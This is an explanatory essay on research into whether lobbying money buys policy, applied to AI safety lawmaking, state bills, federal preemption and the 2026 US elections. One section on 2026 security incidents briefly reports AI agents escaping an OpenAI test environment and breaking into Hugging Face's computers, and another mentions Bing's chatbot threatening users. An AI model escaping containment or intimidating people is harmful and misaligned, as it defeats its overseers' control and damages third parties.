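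### Ninety-eight issues chosen at random

Baumgartner and his four co-authors wanted a fair sample of the issues that lobbyists in Washington work on. They drew organisations from federal lobbying reports, giving the most active ones the highest chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the last issue he or she had dealt with. This produced 98 issues, from trade with China to the fees that clinical social workers could charge in nursing homes. The team interviewed more than 300 people between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for about four years.

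After two years, policy had not changed at all on 68 of the 98 issues, and after four years it still had not changed on 58. Of the 40 issues on which policy did change, the change was large on 27 and modest on 13.

The researchers grouped everyone who wanted the same outcome into a "side", whether or not they worked together, and added up each side's resources. They then checked how often the side with more resources got what it wanted.

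| Resource | Issues compared | How often the side with more of it won |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying spending | 64 | 52% |
| Campaign contributions | 64 | 47% |
| Number of members | 64 | 53% |
| Wealth of the businesses on the side | 37 | 48% |
| Former officials working as lobbyists | 40 | 55% |
| Allies among committee leaders and senior agency officials | 55 | 56% |
| Allies in the White House or party leadership | 31 | 45% |

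None of these rates differs from 50% by more than chance could explain. Baumgartner and colleagues argue that if money bought influence, the split should have been 80 to 20, or at least 60 to 40. For lobbying spending, the table rules out an 80 to 20 split but not a 60 to 40 one. With only 64 issues, an observed rate of 52% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 64%. Winning 60% of disputes instead of half would be a valuable advantage, but this sample is too small to detect it.

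### Why the richer side did not win more often

Lobbyists spend most where they expect the most resistance, so a simple comparison of spending and policy outcomes can make lobbying look useless or counterproductive even when it works. Similarly, hospitals spend more on their sickest patients, so comparing spending with survival would make treatment look useless or harmful. When one side of an issue mobilised, the other usually did too, and only 19 of the 98 issues had a large imbalance of resources.

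Sides also included both rich and poor groups. Telephone companies paid for the whole campaign to abolish a 3% federal tax on phone calls, but they recruited consumer groups and Mexican-American organisations to make the campaign more appealing to the public. Everyone on a side gets the same result, so a poor group with rich allies wins as often as those allies do.

The data are also crude, because American lobbying reports give an organisation's total spending rather than its spending on each issue. A drug company that spends $10 million across 50 issues is counted as spending $10 million on each, including those it barely worked on. Errors like this push any measured link between money and results towards zero.

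Government officials mattered more than any of these resources. They made up about 40% of the people and organisations that pushed for a particular outcome. In the researchers' statistical model, a typical side defending current policy had an 88% chance of keeping it for two years, but only a 29% chance if the president's administration wanted a change. Some of the country's largest computer companies, including Microsoft, Intel and IBM, campaigned to relax export controls on fast computers. They failed because members of the Senate Armed Services Committee did not want to seem weak on defence.

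The 19 lopsided issues come closest to a direct test of money's influence in the study. In seven of them, the richer side defended current policy and succeeded in six. In the other twelve, the richer side wanted a change and succeeded in five. Baumgartner and colleagues take this to suggest that the wealthy side tends to win when resources are unbalanced. But policy changed on 41% of all the issues, so the rich challengers, at 42%, did no better than average. Only the rich defenders did, and there were just seven of them. If each defender had a 60% chance of success regardless of money, at least six of the seven would succeed about one time in six by luck.

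The statistical model, which uses more of the issues, also suggests that money helps both sides but helps defenders more reliably. Moving from the 20th to the 80th percentile in resources relative to opponents raised a defender's chance of success over two years from 76% to 94%. For a challenger, the same move raised the chance of at least a modest change from 17% to 32%. After four years, the benefit of greater resources was weaker for defenders and had disappeared for challengers.

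Businesses beat coalitions that included citizen groups on 9 of the 16 issues where they faced each other, a surprisingly even record given Drutman's ratio. But many of those coalitions had help. One of the clearest victories for a protective rule in the sample was a 90% cut in the sulphur allowed in petrol. Oil refiners fought it, but carmakers sided with environmental groups because cleaner fuel reduced exhaust pollution more effectively than redesigning engines.

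### Whose opinions predict policy

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page used a much larger sample of 1,779 questions from national opinion surveys between 1981 and 2002, each about a proposed policy change. For each question, they estimated support for the change among people on middle incomes and among people at the 90th percentile of income. They also recorded the positions of 43 powerful interest groups and whether the government adopted the change within four years.

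Gilens and Page put the views of affluent people, middle-income people and interest groups into one statistical model. The views of affluent people and interest groups predicted what the government did, while the views of middle-income people predicted almost nothing. Newspapers reported this as proof that the United States was an oligarchy.

The main reply is that the rich and the middle class usually want the same thing. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When Do the Rich Win?*, found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90% of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. Bashir (2015) came to a similar conclusion from the same data and used simulations to show that Gilens and Page's method tends to underestimate the influence of middle-income people. When two groups' opinions rise and fall together, it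 is hard to estimate each group's influence separately, and a model can easily attribute nearly all of it to one of them.

The replies weaken the claim that ordinary citizens have no influence, but they leave mostly intact the finding about interest groups, which seems to contradict Baumgartner's. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) proposes that the positions of a few entrenched groups matter, while the total resources on the two sides cancel out. But Baumgartner and colleagues tested something close to this by counting the groups on each side that appeared in *Fortune* magazine's ranking of the most powerful lobbies, which Gilens and Page also used in choosing their 43 groups. The correlation between this count and success was practically zero.

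Sample size may explain more of the difference. Baumgartner's overall index of resources had a correlation of 0.08 with success, which is not statistically significant among 214 sides but would be among Gilens and Page's 1,779 questions. Their model explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes. Both results are compatible with interest groups having a real but small influence on a typical issue.

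Gilens and Page's sample also leaves out obscure issues, such as depreciation rules for pipelines, where lobbying might be expected to work best. Survey firms ask about subjects that the public has heard of, and Sunlight Foundation's *American Oligarchy* (2014) describes the 1,779 issues in the sample as "high salience".

### Small changes in the odds can be worth buying

An influence too small to detect across 98 issues can still be very profitable. Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, studied every proposal on energy companies' subsidies, taxes and regulation that members of Congress introduced in 2007 and 2008, outside annual spending bills. Kang tracked individual provisions instead of whole bills because provisions often move from one bill to another. A tax credit for solar power, for instance, began in an energy bill that failed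 and became law as part of the 2008 bank bailout. Of the 538 provisions, about 72% never reached the floor of either house, and Congress enacted 45.

Kang estimated that one lobbying group would have to spend at least $3 million to change a policy's chance of enactment by 1.2 percentage points, even if nobody else lobbied. The average policy was worth more than $500 million to a group with a stake in it, so even that small change would be worth more than $6 million. Kang estimated that the average return across all the lobbying in the study was 137% to 152%.

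Part of this result comes from the method. Because companies do not report spending on each policy, Kang inferred it by assuming that every group spent up to the point where another dollar would bring in only a dollar. If each dollar achieves less than the one before, a group that stops at that point must have made a profit on its earlier dollars. The method therefore guarantees a positive return, and the data determine only its size. Kang also modelled only four industry groups: coal, oil and gas, nuclear, and renewable energy. The model leaves out environmental groups, so it cannot show what their money achieved.

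The lobbying on the Waxman–Markey climate bill fits this pattern of diminishing returns. It cost well over 200 times Kang's $3 million but, by Meng and Rode's estimate, changed the odds of passage only about eleven times as much, partly because each side's spending offset some of the other's.

Taxes are an even better target for small, quiet lobbying spending, because a tax break for one company costs every other taxpayer almost nothing. In *Lobbying and Taxes*, Richter, Samphantharak and Timmons (2009) found that among American companies that publish their accounts, those that spent more on lobbying in one year paid a lower effective tax rate in the next. According to their abstract, spending 1% more on lobbying is associated with a tax rate 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points lower.

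That effect is too large to take literally. The federal tax rate on company profits was 35% at the time, so it implies that a firm paying the full rate could have eliminated its tax bill by raising its lobbying budget by between 22% and 70%. The direction of the effect is more credible, but even that could have another cause, since a company with complicated tax affairs may both hire more lobbyists and employ better accountants.

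### Why companies do not spend more

If government decisions are worth billions, it is odd that companies spend only millions trying to influence them. The economist Gordon Tullock raised this puzzle about campaign contributions in the early 1970s. The American sugar growers described earlier, for example, gain at least $1.4 billion a year from a single programme. If politicians were selling policies, growers and their competitors for government favours should be bidding far more than they do.

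In *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2002) argue that people mostly contribute to campaigns much as they give to other causes they enjoy supporting, rather than to buy policy. Richer people give more, and total giving has not risen as a share of the economy for over a century. The federal government grew enormously in that time, so one would expect that share to have risen if donors had been buying its decisions. Only about one in four of the earlier studies they reviewed supported the popular belief that contributions buy legislators' votes. When they controlled for differences between legislators and between their constituents, they found little relationship between contributions and votes.

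This explains contributions from individuals better than those from companies, whose shareholders get little pleasure from them. It also predates the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision, which freed companies to spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates.

Companies may prefer methods other than contributions. Richter and colleagues note that lobbying dominates corporate political spending, so a count of contributions misses most of the money. Diminishing returns are another likely reason. A company's first lobbyist can explain its problem to the right committee, but its fiftieth mostly repeats the others. In Kang's model, the average dollar spent returns more than two dollars, but the last one barely breaks even, so spending more would not be worthwhile.

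Many industries also have no opponent to outspend, and in the contest model described earlier, such an industry has no reason to spend much. This probably explains some of the missing money.

### When business loses in the European Union

Studies of the European Union suggest that American results do not apply everywhere. Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Interest group success in the European Union*, recorded the positions of more than a thousand interest groups and other non-government bodies on 70 proposed European laws. They compared those positions with the final legislation. Overall, business was less successful than citizen groups.

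Business did protect its interests on proposals that few other groups contested, and on those where the European Parliament had a limited role. Members of the Parliament face elections, so they have reason to favour popular causes. When the Parliament has little say, officials and national governments can settle technical questions with the companies that understand them.

However, a group can succeed without having influenced the outcome. A citizen group that wants a stricter law will often succeed if the European Commission, which drafts the proposals, already wanted one, and it might have achieved the same result without lobbying. The sample also includes only laws that the Commission had decided to propose, so it would miss any victories companies won by persuading the Commission not to propose a law. A later book by Dür, Marshall and Bernhagen, *The Political Influence of Business in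 the European Union*, draws the more cautious conclusion that business is no more influential than other interests.

### Where money helps most

These studies suggest that spending has the most effect when few people are paying attention, when it is used to block a policy change, and when nobody is spending on the other side. The evidence is stronger for some of these conditions than for others.

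Evidence on whether public attention changes the effect of spending is mostly indirect. Companies' lobbying appears to benefit them on tax rules and energy provisions that few voters have heard of, and in Europe, business does better where elected politicians are less involved. Baumgartner and colleagues found that well-publicised issues were about as likely to end in a policy change as obscure ones. But they measured how often policy changed, not how much each dollar contributed, and none of these studies compared the effects of the same spending on famous and obscure issues.

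In 18 of Baumgartner's 98 issues, organised interests were active on only one side. Policy changed on 8 of those (44%), compared with 40% of the issues where both sides had organised support. A group that wants a new law therefore gains little from having no organised opponent, because it still has to persuade busy legislators to spend time on its problem, which an industry that wants no change does not have to do. More than 40% of the sides in the study complained that they could not get enough attention or support.

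More recent data have not settled the matter. Leippold and colleagues counted climate lobbying up to 2025 but did not measure whether the spending worked.

### The status-quo advantage

Stopping a proposal is easier than passing one, for reasons that have little to do with money. Suppose a bill has to pass six stages, such as committees and votes in both houses, and has an 80% chance at each. Its overall chance is 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26%. A supporter who makes one stage certain raises that only to 33%. An opponent who cuts the odds at one stage to 40% halves it to 13%, and blocking any one stage entirely defeats the bill. The opponent can also choose a stage run by a friendly chairman.

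Opponents also have an easier argument. Baumgartner and colleagues found that defenders of current policy lobbied less than challengers and relied on raising doubts, arguing that a proposal might cost more than its supporters claimed, fail, or have unexpected side effects. The tobacco companies had used doubt in the same way.

Existing law also reflects earlier lobbying. At the time of Baumgartner's study, American students borrowed from private banks, which charged them fees, and the government guaranteed repayment. The banks were much better organised than the students and had won this arrangement years before, so they only had to keep it. A researcher who looked at each year's proposals might have seen the banks win some small changes and lose others, and concluded that their money made no difference, even though it had helped create the system.

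This may be the most important qualification to Baumgartner's findings. A weak link between money and *changes* in policy is compatible with a strong link between money and the policy a country already has. The second link is very hard to test, because nobody can observe what American law would look like without decades of lobbying. The advantage also does not always last. In 2010, a year after the book appeared, Congress ended the guaranteed student loans and had the government lend to students directly.

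This advantage usually works against protective rules. In most areas of law, a company may sell a new product until a rule forbids it. By the time researchers have evidence of harm, the product has customers and an industry with employees and money to defend it, and the people who want protection have to change the law. CFCs were on the market for about half a century before the United States banned most aerosol uses, and cigarettes were sold for even longer before Congress required even a mild warning. Medicines are the main exception. A manufacturer must show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, so delay and doubt work against the company instead of the public.

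Once a protective rule is in force, it can gain the status-quo advantage, as State Farm showed when it went to court over airbags. But a new rule may be revoked before it gains that advantage. Labour unions spent years asking for federal standards to prevent back injuries and other strains at work, and the Clinton administration issued them only after the election of November 2000. Business groups were furious, and the new Congress revoked the standards within a few months. It used a special procedure for recent regulations that needs only a simple majority in the Senate, so the unions' allies could not block the vote with 41 senators. President Bush's labour secretary promised a comprehensive replacement and then, according to Baumgartner and colleagues, ignored the issue.

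## AI safety laws: who lobbies, and what has passed

AI companies have the status-quo advantage, because in most countries they can release a new model without permission. They also have much more money than the supporters of AI safety laws. Between 2024 and 2026, US governors vetoed or softened the strongest state bills that the industry opposed, and the European Union postponed some of its AI rules. But the industry repeatedly failed to persuade Congress to stop states from regulating AI.

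### What the companies spend

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did little lobbying until recently. In the first quarter of 2025, Anthropic spent $360,000 on lobbying and OpenAI spent $560,000, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Both have since passed $1 million a quarter, although Meta, the owner of Facebook, still spends more than the two combined.

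| Company | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million | $6.0 million | $5.9 million |
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | nearly $2 million | $2.1 million |
| OpenAI | $1.0 million | $1.2 million | $1.5 million |

The second-quarter figures come from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). For the third quarter, Meta's spending comes from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), and the other two figures come from the Argentine news site Infobae.

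Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI companies use, increased its lobbying spending from $640,000 in 2024 to $6 million in 2025. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), put the combined spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. Infobae noticed that the three companies' own filings for that quarter add up to only $5.79 million. It attributes the gap to accounting, because Nvidia uses the tax code's definition of lobbying, which includes lobbying of state governments and appeals to the public, while the other two use the lobbying law's definition, which excludes them. This makes the companies hard to compare, but it doesn't explain why POGO's total is higher than the sum of the filings. POGO may also have counted payments that outside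 lobbying firms reported.

Lobbying firms in Washington earned a record of almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. This total excludes companies' in-house lobbyists but includes the whole fee when AI was one of several subjects. It covers clients on every side, including record labels fighting AI companies over copyright.

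These totals include lobbying on other issues, so they do not show how much anyone spent on AI safety laws. Meta also lobbied on children's online safety, privacy and energy, and Anthropic lobbied on a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. The companies also disagree on some policies. Anthropic has publicly favoured tight limits on chip exports to China, where Nvidia wants to sell chips, so a combined total includes money from both sides of that argument.

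Even the higher figure, $7.5 million, is less than a millionth of the combined value of Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Nvidia was worth close to $6 trillion in October 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic were seeking valuations of up to $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion. The companies may spend so little because they have no well-funded opponent. Hardly any business would profit from safety rules except the firms that would carry out audits.

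### What the other side has

Safety organisations' lobbying is harder to add up, because many of them are research charities that lobby only occasionally. American tax law also limits how much charities can lobby, while companies face no similar cap. A charity that opts for the law's fixed limits may spend at most $1 million a year on lobbying, less than half of what Anthropic reported for the third quarter of 2026. Other charities have to keep lobbying an insubstantial part of their work. A group can set up a separate advocacy organisation without such a limit, but donations to that organisation are not tax-deductible.

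The number of lobbyists gives a rough idea of the imbalance. A study by Cheng and Tanglis found that industry had hired 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023. The other 15% worked for everyone else, so safety groups employed an even smaller share. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". POGO points out that some of the companies favour more oversight, so this is an exaggeration.

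Industry also appears more often at congressional hearings. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counted 102 witnesses on AI in 2025, up from 5 in 2017. Industry's share rose from 13% to 37%, more than any other group's, and academia's fell to 15%. The 13% can't be the share for 2017 alone, because one witness out of five would be 20%. Committees choose their own witnesses, so these shares reflect legislators' preferences as much as companies' efforts to be heard.

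### Influence that lobbying reports miss

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in early 2024 with congressional staff, academics and think-tank experts about how the industry influences American policy. Direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up as an important channel in 13 interviews. Agenda-setting, which means influencing the questions officials think about, came up in 15. For example, a company might argue that any rule would help China win an AI race, or promote its own voluntary safety policy as the natural model for a law.

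In ten interviews, interviewees mentioned companies' influence on universities, which depend on the companies for money and computing power. In nine, they mentioned companies' control of information about their own systems. Donations came up in only four interviews, but the industry's election spending has grown enormously since then.

Most of the experts feared weak rules or none at all, but most did not think industry had already captured American AI policy, meaning turned it against the public interest. The interviews show which channels experts worry about, not how much each one changes policy. Wei and colleagues did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI, and such people might have described the same meetings as useful advice.

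Personal access can matter more than a lobbying budget. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, built a close relationship with President Trump and lobbied for months to sell more advanced chips to China. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

Written comments to federal agencies look like a less worrying channel for industry influence than critics had supposed. Agencies invite comments before they make rules, and a company could in theory overwhelm an agency with technical material. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, and universities,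 governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that comments alone give industry control of the information regulators see. They did not study private meetings or test whether agencies followed anyone's advice.

### California's veto and the laws that followed

California's legislature passed the first major American bill on catastrophic risks from AI, SB 1047, in August 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and it would have required their developers to take precautions against disasters such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and, after getting many of them, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

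Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it regulated models by their size rather than by the risk of their uses. Industry opposition probably mattered, but several California members of Congress had also asked him to veto the bill, and some prominent academics had criticised it.

A year later Newsom signed a weaker law, SB 53. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm and set fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated it down to roughly California's terms and signed it in December 2025. The law takes effect in January 2027.

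| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk of disaster | Yes | No | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million | $1 million, $3 million for repeat violations |

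Most of the industry wanted no state law of this kind. The laws that passed largely require the biggest developers to publish and follow safety plans, which several of them were already writing voluntarily. Anthropic endorsed SB 53. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees suggested that a large company might support such a law because it costs the company little and makes competitors meet the same standard.

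The weaker laws still give governments information they previously lacked. In autumn 2026, Virginia's governor ordered a state task force to ask AI companies for the confidential reports they give other regulators, including those in New York under the RAISE Act, according to Blank Rome's *The BR Privacy, Security & AI Download* (2026).

Illinois has since gone further than California and New York with SB 315, which requires outside audits. Connecticut also passed a broad AI law in 2026. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, opposed the Connecticut bill at a hearing and then asked the governor to veto it, but he signed it.

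### The argument for waiting

In his veto message, Newsom wrote that California's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". The members of Congress who opposed SB 1047 had likewise written that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that such demands for evidence can delay rules indefinitely, as they did for tobacco and fossil fuels.

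They argue in part that the companies hold much of the evidence. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes threatened its users, and Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong. Evidence is also scarcest for kinds of harm that have not happened yet. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before the launch that destroyed it, and those successes helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings.

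Casper and colleagues therefore want governments to start with rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to document risks and report incidents. By that standard, SB 53 and the RAISE Act are more useful than the comparison with SB 1047 suggests.

The comparison with tobacco is limited because scientists agreed by 1965 that smoking causes lung cancer, whereas forecasts of an AI catastrophe in 2024 rested mainly on reasoning about future systems. Someone who asked for more evidence about AI might have been right that there was little. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that people who call for evidence-based policy are a diverse group, but object that in one prominent article of this kind, five of the 17 authors had ties to AI companies that the article did not disclose.

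The economist Steven Callander gives a different reason not to wait in *Regulating AI* (2025). He argues that regulators are in a race with the industry. They can learn what harm a technology does mainly by watching people use it, which requires the industry to grow. But a larger industry has more money and more employees who vote, so by the time regulators know the right rule, they may no longer be able to pass it.

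The contest model can illustrate this with invented numbers. Suppose the industry and the rule's supporters each have a top stake of $500 million, so the rule has a 50% chance of passing. If the industry's top stake doubles every year and the supporters' stays the same, then after three years the industry's is $4 billion and the rule's chance is one in nine. Proposing a crude rule today that could prevent 60% of the harm would prevent 30% on average, while waiting three years to propose a perfect rule would prevent 11% on average and nothing in the meantime.

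Callander suggests giving an agency clear authority over AI before the industry is strong enough to prevent it. He also suggests keeping the parts of the industry with the most money separate from the parts with the most jobs and public sympathy. His argument is weaker if public concern grows along with the industry. He lists public sympathy as one source of an industry's political power, and by late 2026 AI companies had less of that sympathy than their wealth might suggest.

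### The attempts to override state laws

State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, by CCIA's count. Most large AI companies would prefer a single national standard, and many have supported federal preemption of state laws. Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA, made a reasonable argument for this on a panel in December 2026, saying that inconsistent requirements could impose particularly heavy costs on smaller businesses (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). But preemption without strong federal rules would leave developers with very few duties.

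Congress has so far refused to preempt state AI laws. A large budget bill in 2025 would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that part. An attempt to put preemption into the annual defence bill also failed. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), President Trump instead signed an executive order in December 2025 that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

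An executive order is not a law, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has the legal power to override state laws. Even so, federal pressure appears to have affected some states. Colorado rewrote its 2024 AI law after the Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued, but before any court had ruled. The new version relies mainly on notices to the people affected. EPIC complained that the rewrite removed many safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

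In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill to require published safety plans, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. It passed a House committee without dissent. The White House then wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the Senate. Voters do not seem to have held the bill against Fiefia, who won a primary against a sitting state senator by 69.5% to 30.5% (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). He plans to introduce the bill again.

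In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered the industry's opponents a draft House bill that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and, in return, required audits of the largest developers twice a year (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). Unions and consumer groups objected. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Within two weeks, 203 state legislators from 42 states had signed a letter against the freeze.

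The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, was narrower. It would stop states from creating new duties for AI developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. That would prevent other states from copying Illinois.

This record fits Baumgartner and colleagues' finding that money helps defenders of current policy more reliably than challengers. The AI industry did well when it needed a governor to veto or soften a bill, but its money has not yet been enough to get Congress to act on preemption.

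### Europe's delay

The industry did get the law changed in the European Union. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing whom to hire or lend to, and those duties were due to begin in August 2026. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The EU delayed the duties by 16 months, to December 2027. It delayed the duties for high-risk AI inside products such as medical devices by a year, to August 2028.

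Companies have good access to the officials who propose European laws. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees cited a count showing that 77% of the registered meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023 were with industry. But another reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were late. The delay did not cover the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, which matter more for catastrophic risks. Those rules, which include risk assessments for the most powerful models, have applied since August 2025.

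### Do safety rules protect the largest companies?

Some critics think concern about AI safety helps the companies it is meant to restrain. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, casts safety advocates as the Baptists in Yandle's story and the leading AI developers as the bootleggers. Costly rules would help the leading developers if those rules hurt smaller rivals more. This is one reason Philip Morris backed tobacco regulation. R Street estimates that the price of AI models, adjusted for quality, has fallen by about 80% since 2023. Companies under that much competitive pressure have a reason to want rules that hold back their rivals.

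Callander's account partly supports this. He expects the first companies in a market to lobby for standards that suit their own technology, which would discourage newcomers from trying a different approach.

The argument is less convincing for AI because the bills mainly target large developers. The FRONTIER Act applies only to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, which costs far more than most start-ups can afford. SB 53 and Fiefia's bill reserve their heaviest duties for companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. The compute threshold may not protect small companies forever, because many more developers will eventually be able to afford that many operations as computing gets cheaper.

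The largest companies have also not behaved as the theory predicts. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, which they should have welcomed if strict rules protected them. Only three of Wei and colleagues' interviews discussed the use of AI rules to limit competition, and one of those experts thought that regulatory barriers to entry hardly mattered when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. The theory fits SB 53 better, because that law requires little of companies that already publish safety plans. Anthropic may have endorsed it for that reason, out of concern about the risks, or both.

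Another objection is that AI's benefits are diffuse too. If a rule delays a useful medical system by a year, the patients who would have benefited never find out and can't lobby against it. CCIA's chief economist estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions, but some people would certainly gain from faster adoption.

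However, those people have allies with money. A company that hopes to sell the medical system loses sales when a rule delays it, so it has a reason to lobby for patients to get it sooner, whereas nobody earns money when an accident is avoided. R Street's argument is stronger for entrepreneurs who have not started their companies yet, because no existing developer wants to help its future competitors. Investors represent these entrepreneurs to some extent. Andreessen Horowitz, which makes its money by backing new companies, paid outside lobbyists $1 million in 2025, more than three times as much as the year before.

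### The 2026 security incidents and the White House accord

In July 2026 some AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from an OpenAI test environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. By September AI companies had disclosed further incidents, some involving government websites. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how the debate changed that month, when a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI could threaten human existence, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down.

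Congress did not act. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. Fast-tracking generally requires the consent of every senator, so a single senator can block it. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) described a fairly weak measure on the electricity costs of AI as the only one Congress might pass before the November elections.

On 29 September President Trump, who had called the safety warnings a "hoax" earlier that month, signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, who promised internal controls, board supervision and outside audits. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. The companies accepted in principle the audits that Newsom had vetoed, but without a regulator that could fine them for skipping them. Some of the executives may have had better motives than the tobacco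 companies that promoted voluntary codes, since Amodei had asked for a slowdown before the accord. But a company that signed only to avoid a law would have made the same promises.

In October Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force", a group of officials with 120 days to assess AI's risks and opportunities. Meanwhile, the FTC demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about the security incidents, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

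The incidents made AI more prominent in the November elections, but so did other worries. In one exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The question combined AI with data centres, so some of those voters may have been thinking of their electricity bills. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies, lists jobs, energy bills and children's use of chatbots among the concerns candidates campaigned on.

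After Democrats won both houses of Congress, the FRONTIER Act began to move away from what the industry wanted. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also require more reporting of safety incidents and add audits for companies that use AI systems to help build new ones. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. Even if all the Democrats support the bill, it will need four Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate. It will then need the signature of the president, who has spent a year trying to override the state laws it would protect.

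## The 2026 US elections: AI money on both sides

The November 2026 elections, which gave Democrats both houses of Congress, were the first in which AI companies and their investors funded large campaigns both for and against stricter AI regulation. The side that wanted stricter rules may have spent more, which makes these elections the strongest challenge to the claim that AI safety is always outspent. A Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit put that side's spending at more than $63 million, against at least $54 million for its opponents.

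### Leading the Future and Public First

Much of the money went through super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. Leading the Future, the first big AI super PAC, started in August 2025. Its main donors are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the firm's two founders, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave $25 million with his wife Anna. The group wants light national rules in place of state laws, and it opposes any rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development", according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). It passes most of its money to two other super PACs: Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans.

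Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First a few months later to oppose it. Public First wants stricter oversight of AI and opposes preemption of state laws. Its central organisation, Public First Action, is a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. It funds three super PACs, one for Democrats, one for Republicans and one for both.

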